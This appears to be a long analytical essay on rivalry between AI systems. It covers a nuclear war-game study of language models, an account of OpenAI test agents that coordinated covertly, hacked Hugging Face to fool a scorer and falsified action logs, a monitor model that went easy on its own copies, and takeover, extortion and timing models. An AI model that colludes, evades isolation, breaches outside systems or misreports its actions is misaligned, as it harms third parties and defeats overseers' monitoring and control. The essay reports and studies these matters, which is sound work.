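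A transition would give a rival AI faction a deadline. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 act in December because the aligned AI is about to overtake them. If GPT-5.2's behaviour is typical, years of restraint would be weak evidence of how an AI would act with only weeks left.

However, the change may be partly due to luck. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If every game were a coin toss, a given pair of models would show a reversal this complete about 3% of the time. The deadline games also had more alarming stories, such as a coup or an expected nuclear attack. Payne admits he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, though he thinks the deadline mattered more because each model behaved consistently across different stories.

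### Nuclear strikes and nuclear threats

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. In the one game without nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

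The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often the models used these weapons. It seems to include every action above a certain level of aggression, and two of those actions only threaten an attack. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a game whose instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Claude never reached it. The models apparently treated total destruction as a limit, whereas human leaders since 1945 have treated any use of nuclear weapons as one.

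Threats rarely worked. After a model took any nuclear action, its opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. For nuclear use specifically, Payne's paper gives a figure of 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats to act if the opponent took a particular step, and opponents backed off after 77 of them (27%).

Payne concludes that threats provoked more than they deterred. His count of explicit threats is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 73% that failed include every case in which the opponent carried on as before. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often didn't follow through. But Claude had a better reputation for following through, and only 29% of its 34 threats succeeded, hardly more than the 27% overall.

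These results are discouraging for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on threats of sabotage. A government deciding whether to back down might ask an AI for advice, and these models almost never chose anything like backing down. They could make eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model made any of them in any game, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The most conciliatory thing a model did was return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

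### How much the rules explain

Fearon's theory suggests a reason for this. Under the theory, two sides have room for a deal only when fighting would cause losses that the deal would avoid. In Payne's game, nuclear strikes destroy soldiers and weapons, but territory decides who wins, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Civilian deaths don't affect the score. A country can suffer several nuclear strikes and still win, unless both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. Because fighting did so little harm that counted in the game, the two sides had almost nothing to bargain over.

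The models also had no good way to make peace. A model could stop fighting and propose a ceasefire, but its opponent's promises weren't binding, and the model would lose territory if the opponent attacked on the same turn.

The instructions also discouraged concessions. One scenario told the models that their allies would defect if the models appeared weak, and another said that all options "must be considered" to save the regime. In one game, GPT-5.2 noted that territory was the only measure of victory. A person given the same instructions who wanted to win might well have refused to make concessions too.

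Another possibility is that the models were playing a part. Their training data included a great deal about the Cold War, and a model that recognises a war game has no reason to avoid destroying cities that aren't real. Payne answers that each model behaved similarly whichever country it led, and that the three behaved very differently from each other when given the same instructions. This makes it unlikely that they were all copying the same history, but it doesn't show that any of them would act this way if the weapons were real.

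The lack of concessions may be due more to the game than to the models. The game is a less likely explanation for the differences between the models, since all three played by the same rules. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rewarded peaceful answers, and that the threat of certain defeat can overcome that restraint. He can't check this from outside OpenAI. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. By late 2026, these three models were well behind the best ones.

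### Older games between models

Payne's results fit earlier work that he summarises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis. These models are very old, and the studies are mainly useful as a sign that the problem didn't begin with GPT-5.2.

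Models can also cooperate with rivals when the rules reward it. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents that exploited them. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished those that cheated, while Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent.

Each company's models therefore had recognisable habits in a game without nuclear weapons, and Payne found similar habits in his war game, which used models a generation newer. If this holds for more powerful AIs, the outcome of a rivalry could depend on which companies built the two sides. A cooperative AI might work well with a similar AI but be easily exploited by a ruthless one, as GPT-5.2 was in the games without deadlines.

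### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face attack that they had allies. In early July 2026, OpenAI started a hacking test in which tens of thousands of agents each tried to break into a piece of software. OpenAI says that an internal research model, about the same size as its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the attack that followed, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

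The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought.

The designers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software system. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

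At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. But a month later, METR concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, and believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

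Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers to get around a check they believed OpenAI was running on how they got their answers. METR understands that OpenAI wasn't checking this, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

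According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had already communicated with each other unexpectedly in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### Why the agents helped each other

The agents quickly organised themselves. One agent passed its research on to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing time left. The newcomer began coordinating hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents agreed on short commands for claiming a job, pausing work or vetoing a plan, but they still duplicated work and sometimes clashed.

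Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful for the group. Others acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little computing time left. One recruiter pressured an agent by pointing out that the agent had already seen a forbidden answer, so it had no score to lose, while hundreds of others could benefit. Such sacrifices look less impressive given that many of these agents expected to fail anyway.

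More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain their behaviour, but METR didn't investigate how it arose.

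Copies of a present model can evidently form a large group against their developer's wishes, without a plan or any wish for power. This supports the worry about collusion, but it is much weaker evidence that two rival AIs would ally. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all the copies, so they had nothing to compete over and nothing to gain by betraying each other. Agent-4 and Deep-1, by contrast, would each prefer to take power alone.

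The agents in the attack were also very similar. METR estimates that about 95% were copies of the research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was some cooperation between different models, but both came from OpenAI. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. The behaviour is therefore less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models, but this doesn't mean that one company's agents would work with another's.

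Thane Ruthenis argued that superintelligences would find it easy to conspire because they would think alike. The Hugging Face agents provide a little support for this. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, which METR thinks may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But thinking alike didn't make copies cooperate in Payne's war game. When Claude played itself, the two sides reached nuclear use by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. The two Claudes had opposite goals, while the Hugging Face agents shared a goal, and this difference seems to have mattered more than how similar the models were.

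### Isolation and honest records

The attack also casts doubt on two methods people might use against an AI faction. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, researchers catch Agent-4 by cutting its copies off from each other and comparing their stories. OpenAI had also tried to isolate its agents, but they found a way around the isolation within hours of starting to look. Comparing stories works only if the researchers know about every channel between the copies, and a stronger AI would presumably be better at finding one they had missed.

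People also need to trust the records of what an AI has done. Some agents tried to falsify these records because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 96 of the records that METR studied, about 7%, contained an action that wasn't what it appeared to be. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never people, and they didn't alter their written reasoning. But a method that can fool a scorer might also fool an inspector, and an agreement between two AI powers would probably need inspectors who could rely on such records.

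METR can't rule out that it missed more sophisticated falsification. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important is missing apart from what it points out in the text. The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves, and they didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

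### When one AI reports on another

People could gain a lot from rivalry between AIs if each exposed the other's wrongdoing. METR accidentally tested this when it investigated an attack in which copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had the same model do most of the analysis.

METR found that the AI analysing the agents' activity often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used a stolen login to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, disguised by an innocuous description. The AI's analysis didn't make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the AI to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

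The investigators saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, though they weren't confident that they would have noticed. It also made many ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, so incompetence may partly explain its generous judgments. It still reported a great deal, and most of the unflattering details about OpenAI's models were found with the help of an OpenAI model. METR says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

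A model from another company might be stricter, because it would have less in common with the agents it was judging. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same records to models from several companies and counting how often each one reports behaviour that human experts consider deceptive. If all the models were equally lenient, using a second company's AI to monitor the first would provide much less protection than people might hope.

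### What stronger rivals could do differently

Some of the failures in 2026 came from poor judgment. Claude and Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 when it was in a desperate position, and the Hugging Face agents did a great deal of work because of a check that did not exist. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would probably also be better at building a false reputation and choosing when to abandon it.

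Superintelligent rivals might also have options that these models lacked, such as inspecting each other's weights or building a joint successor to enforce a treaty. The models in Payne's games couldn't commit themselves to anything, so their failure to make peace doesn't show what AIs would do if they could make binding commitments.

The largest difference between these systems and a misaligned superintelligence may be their goals. The models in the war game got their goals from a page of instructions, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a good score on a test. Neither had anything else to lose. A superintelligence with goals for the distant future might be more patient than GPT-5.2 was on turn 19, because it could lose everything in a failed attack. It might also be more willing to kill people if it judged that it would lose more by waiting.

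Better experiments could settle some of this for present models. Researchers could repeat the war game with rules that count every death as a loss and let the two sides sign an agreement that the game enforces. If the models then made concessions, the original rules were probably the reason they made none before. A test of alliances would need models that come from different companies and have conflicting goals, a reason for them to work together against the people supervising them, and a reward for reporting the other model instead. But a misaligned AI waiting for a better opportunity would try to pass such a test, and it would have a good chance of succeeding if it could tell that it was being tested.

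## How a conflict between AIs could harm or help people

Nobody died in Payne's war game or in the attack on Hugging Face. A war between much stronger AIs could kill billions of people, even if neither AI was hostile to them. But a rival could also stop an AI that would otherwise have taken over.

### People as bystanders

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people alive, on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so his reasons are more useful than his numbers.

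Killing people can help an AI win. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI is likely to kill more people than a stronger one, because it would find it harder to be sure of victory without a massacre. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. Several moderately powerful AIs could therefore be deadlier than one overwhelmingly powerful AI.

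Industrial growth could also kill people. An AI that covered the Earth with factories might boil the oceans or destroy the ecosystems people depend on. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow this growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive.

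An AI in a race can lose much more by protecting people. Suppose two AIs start level and each doubles its factories every two months. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with 41% of the factories and its rival with 59%. If space is then divided in proportion to factories, the pause loses it about 9% of everything instead of a billionth. Greenblatt lists this kind of industrial race as one situation in which slight concern for people wouldn't be enough. If the AIs paused together, each would keep its half, but each would have to verify that the other had stopped.

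An AI that still needs people has a reason to spare them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. Nobody would be left to run the power stations or repair the chip factories. This reason lasts only until robots can do the work, and it protects humanity as a whole more than any particular country, because an AI could destroy its rival's cities and still have plenty of workers elsewhere.

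In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back if factories start to push them out, and thinks a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, people wouldn't remain bystanders for long, and an AI at war with another AI would have a military reason to get rid of them.

### People as hostages

An AI can use people as hostages if its opponent cares about them. Suppose a misaligned AI threatens to release a disease unless its rival hands over a tenth of its compute. A rival that didn't care about people would ignore the threat, so making it would be pointless. An aligned AI might hand over the compute, so its concern for people exposes them to a danger they wouldn't face if neither AI cared about them.

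Tobias Baumann, who studies ways to prevent extreme suffering, explains in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion works best when the extortionist can gain a lot compared with what it risks, and when the target would lose far more than the extortionist if the threat were carried out. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Alice could gain twice what she risks, and pressing the button would cost Bob 20 times as much as it would cost her.

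An aligned AI facing the disease threat is in a worse position than Bob. Losing a city's population could matter far more to it than losing some chips, while its rival might lose almost nothing by releasing the disease. It also can't deter the rival with a similar threat, because the rival doesn't care about people.

A counterthreat would have to target something the rival values. In Baumann's example, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press his in response, Alice loses $2,500 by pressing hers, more than the $1,000 she could gain. An aligned AI may have no comparable way to threaten a rival that has copies in many places.

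Baumann suggests that other AIs could help by making extortion less attractive, if several powerful parties share the target's values and would retaliate together. A threat against a city would then provoke retaliation from every AI that cared about people. But more AIs could also mean more extortionists, each making a larger threat than the last, and no target could satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively thinks such competing threats wouldn't work very well, because a target that faces many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

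### Why a refusal has to be believable

If Bob would never pay and Alice knew it, she would gain nothing by threatening him. Paying also encourages others to make threats, which is one reason the United States has a public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands.

But a policy of never giving in prevents threats only if the rival believes it. Say Alice will press her button if Bob refuses, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will pay. The threat is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500 = $250 to her, so she makes it. If Bob sticks to his policy, he loses $10,000, ten times what paying would have cost him. To deter her, he has to convince her that the chance he will refuse is more than two-thirds. If he has his own button and is certain to use it, he only has to convince her that the chance is above 29%.

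A target's announcement that it won't give in to a threat proves little, because a target that secretly planned to pay would have the same reason to make it. An AI could instead let its rival read its code. Yet Baumann finds no obvious solution even if each side can predict the other perfectly. The threatener might give up because it sees that the target will never pay, or the target might pay because it sees that the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat.

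An aligned AI has a further problem because it answers to people. Its rival may believe that the AI would refuse to give in to a threat, but doubt that a president would let a city's people die to discourage future threats. The rival could then take its demand straight to the president, whose decision it couldn't predict by reading the AI's code.

### When an AI carries out its threat

Once a target has refused a demand, carrying out the threat usually gains the extortionist nothing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) compares this waste to war, since the extortionist uses resources on the attack and may face retaliation. An AI might still go through with it to make its next threat more credible, or because it had made itself unable to back down. It might also carry out part of the threat at the start to show it is serious, in which case people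 would suffer even if the target later gave in.

Human law limits how people can commit to threats. Clifton points out that courts enforce contracts, but that the law typically doesn't let someone arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. AIs that could bind themselves to anything wouldn't have this limit.

The worst possibilities are s-risks, or suffering risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". Conflict between AIs is one possible cause. If they fail to compromise, an AI may create suffering as a tactic, even if none of them has suffering as a goal. The victims could be people or enormous numbers of digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether such minds can suffer.

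To carry out a threat of mass suffering, an AI would need the power to cause it and an opponent that cares about it. Bargaining would also have to fail, and the AI would have to follow through even though this would leave it worse off. A vengeful AI might be more willing to do so. DiGiovanni warns that an AI trained on human writing could imitate human vengefulness, and gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example.

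DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence for them, and most AIs would have other goals. He still considers them a possible priority, because the suffering could be so great and few people work on preventing it. He also argues that aligning AIs with human intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent s-risks. An AI that shares human concerns may be an extortionist's most promising target. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes surrogate goals, which would direct such threats at something harmless.

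### Competition that uses up what people need

People could also die without any war or threat. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is responsible.

The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It soon does most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone outside the network. They replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Governments can't keep track of what the companies are doing, and the low prices make it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed.

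By the time people are sure that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, which machines can do without.

In other versions, the software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves to keep up. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. All of these versions end the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, making one company safe might change little if competition pushes the others in the same direction.

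A good objection to Critch's story is that a company with an aligned AI could automate just as fully and compete just as well, then spend its profits on what its owners wanted, presumably including breathable air. The reasoning behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that people with enough aligned AIs should keep most of what they started with. The companies in Critch's story have goals that came from training and that nobody really understands, so misalignment may cause much of the damage he blames on competition.

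But an AI's loyalty to its company's owners doesn't prevent harm when the damage falls on everyone. For example, ten companies might each have a process that earns 3 units and does 10 units of damage to the water supply, spread equally among the owners of all ten. Each company's owners would gain 3 from using the process and bear only 1 of the damage it does, so a perfectly loyal AI would use it. If all ten companies did, each group of owners would gain 3, lose 10 and end up 7 worse off. All of them would benefit from a ban, and aligned AIs might be good at negotiating one. This kind of competition is most dangerous when an agreement also fails.

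Critch would give AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside and reduce the pressure to compete. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) treat events that kill nearly everyone as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

### How rivals could protect people

A rival can prevent a catastrophe just by being hard to defeat. If an AI has a 90% chance of defeating any one opponent, and the fights are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten opponents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an attacker has to divide its resources among its targets and that a failed attack could bring retaliation or end valuable trade. In their models, an AI with more opponents is more inclined to defend itself instead of attacking. A misaligned AI might therefore never start a takeover that it would have attempted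 if it had no rivals.

A rival AI faction doesn't have to be aligned to help people, but it helps only if it is strong enough in time to block or delay the transition and wouldn't carry out something equally bad itself.

Rivals can also expose each other. If five AIs know about a plot and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. But copies of the same model might all make the same choice. More than 90% of the long-standing users of the Hugging Face agents' message board joined the attack, so hundreds of copies may be little more likely to report a plot than one copy. People also have to work out which accusations are true. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, many governments failed to do this with Agent-4.

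People could have more bargaining power in a coalition than their own strength suggests. Suppose one AI has 45% of the world's military and industrial power, another has 40%, people have 15%, and any side with more than half wins. Neither AI can win alone, but either could win with people's help. People therefore have as much bargaining power as the leading AI, which is three times as strong. If that AI grows to 51%, it can win without allies, and people lose all of their bargaining power.

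The two AIs could also join forces against people, although an AI might have to give up less to ally with people if they asked mainly for the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI may avoid killing people for a while to keep its human allies. The danger comes after the AI wins and no longer needs them. Goldstein expects this kind of commitment problem between people and AIs.

### One AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one, but their preference depends on how likely any given AI is to be aligned and how likely the AIs are to end up in a lasting conflict.

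Clifton says research on the balance of power between states suggests that a single dominant AI isn't clearly better for anyone mainly worried about conflict. It looks better at first sight because it would have nobody left to fight.

A small example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and each is aligned or not independently of the others. People are safe if and only if enough of the AIs are aligned and no lasting war breaks out. The table compares the ten AIs with a single AI that has the same chance of being aligned as each of them. The last column gives the highest risk of war at which ten AIs would be at least as safe as one.

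| Chance that each AI is aligned | Aligned AIs needed out of ten | Safety with one AI | Safety with ten AIs and no war | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 65% | 85% |
| 10% | 3 | 10% | 7% | None |
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 95% | 47% |
| 90% | 3 | 90% | Almost 100% | 10% |

When alignment usually fails, ten AIs are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect people, even with a high risk of war. But if protecting people takes three aligned AIs, having only one AI is safer, even without a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest when alignment is difficult and a few aligned AIs have a lot of influence. As developers get better at alignment, having many AIs adds less protection, and people should accept less risk of war to get it.

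If all ten AIs share the same flaws, the table overstates how safe they are, because any risk of war between them makes ten AIs less safe than one.

A single AI is one gamble, but the risk from independent AIs grows over time because they could go to war in any year. If each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, at least three of the ten must be aligned in a group of ten, and the risk of war is 2% a year, then ten AIs are safer than one for about three decades. After 32 years, the accumulated risk of war makes one AI safer. People in a world with many AIs would therefore need the AIs to reach a lasting settlement eventually, even if the balance between them worked well at first.

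### What people could be left with

Whether people survive a conflict and how well they live afterwards are separate questions. So is how much of the future they still control.

| Outcome | How a conflict could lead to it | People alive at the time | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A war with biological weapons, or an industrial race that nobody slows down | Everyone dies | Humanity has none |
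| Survival in a damaged world | A war that stops short of killing everyone, or factories that ruin the environment | Many die and the rest may live badly | Depends on who wins |
| Survival under a compromise | The AIs or their owners share power and keep the agreement | Most live, perhaps very well | People keep a substantial share |
| Survival with most of the future given away | An aligned AI buys peace, or a misaligned winner spares people | Most may live, perhaps very well | AIs with other goals control most of it |

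The damaged world could be very bleak. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and put them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks that preserving the Earth would still probably take less than a billionth of the available resources, but that keeping people only as software might take closer to a trillionth. An AI that cares just enough to prevent human extinction may therefore not preserve the Earth.

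Giving most of the future away looks far worse to someone who also cares about future people, as with the division of space in the 2026 scenario. If threats were carried out, people could survive in conditions worse than death, which complicates the ranking further. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent extreme suffering might give up a large part of the future to avoid even a small risk of it.

These priorities also affect the choice between one AI and many. In the example where each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, one aligned AI is enough to protect people. If Greenblatt is right that humanity would survive a misaligned takeover 75% of the time, a single AI gives humanity a 77.5% chance of survival. Ten AIs give it about 91% if there is no war and people also survive 75% of the time when none of the ten is aligned. If a lasting war would kill everyone, ten AIs are the better choice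 only when the risk of war is below about 15%. The limit was 85% when being safe meant having an aligned AI to protect people's interests. Someone who wants people to keep influence over the future should therefore accept far more risk of war than someone who only wants humanity to survive.

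## What a delayed transition costs and saves: Bostrom's timing model

Delaying the transition can cause deaths or prevent them, depending on what it would have brought. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies this trade-off. He asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people alive now can expect to live.

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation but will die without it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes sense only if the patient can survive the wait.

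### Now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch a superintelligence today or never build one. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

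(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone would take the first gamble themselves. The average of 42 years comes from a 3% chance of living for many centuries and a 97% chance of dying today. Bostrom's fuller models account for this dislike of risk and also include the option of waiting.

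### How long to wait

The timing model has four main inputs:

- the chance that launching today would kill everyone;
- the share of that risk that safety work removes each year, so that progress of 10% turns a 50% risk into 45% after one year;
- the death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year;
- the death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.

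A year of waiting removes less and less risk as the risk shrinks, but it costs the same share of lives every year. At some point the two balance. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after, and *r* is the rate of safety progress, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If progress compounds continuously, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of the remaining risk removed each year. When *g* is 10%, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. If an AI starts with a 50% risk, its risk falls to that threshold after 9.4 years. The table gives some of the other waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

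| Safety progress per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

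In Bostrom's model, the longest waits are worthwhile when safety work progresses at an intermediate speed, because very fast work is finished early and very slow work isn't worth waiting for unless the risk is extreme.

Bostrom then adds people's preferences one at a time. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the last lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding a typical dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years. Launching the AI at that point would still carry a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

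### The best time to pause

Safety work probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more once they have the finished AI to study, and then to run out of easy problems. In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. For an AI that would have a 50% risk if launched today, the best pause begins when the AI is ready and lasts 1.3 years.

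If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would often do best to hurry at first and pause at the end. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A hostile rival can make a pause more dangerous. In another of Bostrom's examples, AGI is available now with an 80% risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If the ordinary death rate doubles during the pause, perhaps because of a war or new biological weapons, the best pause shrinks to 2.6 years. If medicine short of superintelligence cuts the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause grows to 18 years. A truce between two AI powers could therefore be valuable even if it didn't make either AI safer, because fewer people would die during the wait.

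### A death rate that is too high

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. His model uses a death rate more than three times as high, 2.5% a year, because at that constant rate people live an average of 40 more years. Real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age, so the model has too many people dying in the first years of a delay.

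With a death rate of 0.76%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The remaining risk at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%. Twenty years is probably too long, because people alive today would be older by then and would die at a higher rate. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is probably between 9.4 and 20 years, which makes his case for a quick launch weaker than it looks.

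### What one year must achieve

A simpler calculation uses only the number of deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If a good transition would end all these deaths, 0.73% of the people alive would die during a one-year delay. To save as many lives as are lost, the delay must lower the chance that everyone dies by about 0.7 percentage points.

That figure assumes that the risk is small. When it is large, delay is cheaper, because many of the people who die during the year would have been killed by the AI anyway. If *p* is the risk of launching now and *d* is the share of people who die in a year, the risk has to fall by

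(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fall in risk that a year's delay must bring |
|---|---|
| The risk is small and a good transition ends all deaths | 0.7 points |
| Launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.4 points |
| Launching now has a 90% chance of killing everyone | 0.07 points |
| A good transition prevents only half of deaths | 0.4 points |
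| Cures give the people they save ten more years each, while a catastrophe costs everyone 50 years | 0.15 points |
| The death rate is 2.5%, as in Bostrom's model | 2.5 points |

Safety progress of 10% a year would easily meet the target for an AI with a 50% risk, since the risk would fall by 5 percentage points in the first year. For an AI with a 5% risk, it would fall by only 0.5 points, and a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved.

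### Chosen and forced delays

Of the delays people might choose, Bostrom is most positive about one in which the leader uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so a leader can't pause for a year if its rival is seven weeks behind. If the United States and China were level, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

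He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative states or secret programmes, and an exemption for national security could push it into the armed forces. One country might accuse another of cheating and start a conflict. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous.

Bostrom's break-even calculation allows some inferences about a delay that a rival forces on the leader, though he doesn't model one. Suppose launching an AI now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of survivors is then 6.56 billion. If its developers choose to wait a year and safety work lowers the risk to 18%, that number rises by about 115 million, to about 6.67 billion, even after 60 million ordinary deaths.

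If a rival causes the delay by sabotaging the project, and the developers spend the year repairing servers and fending off further attacks, the risk stays at 20%. About 6.51 billion people survive, 48 million fewer than without the delay. To offset that loss, the developers would have to lower the risk to about 19.4% while under attack.

A forced delay could also be far better than leaving the timing to the leader, who might never have chosen to wait. Say a company in a close race is about to launch an AI with a 50% risk, and sabotage stops it for a year. If researchers can still study the finished AI, and the risk falls as fast as in Bostrom's example, it drops to about 28%, and the average number of survivors rises from 4.1 billion to 5.8 billion.

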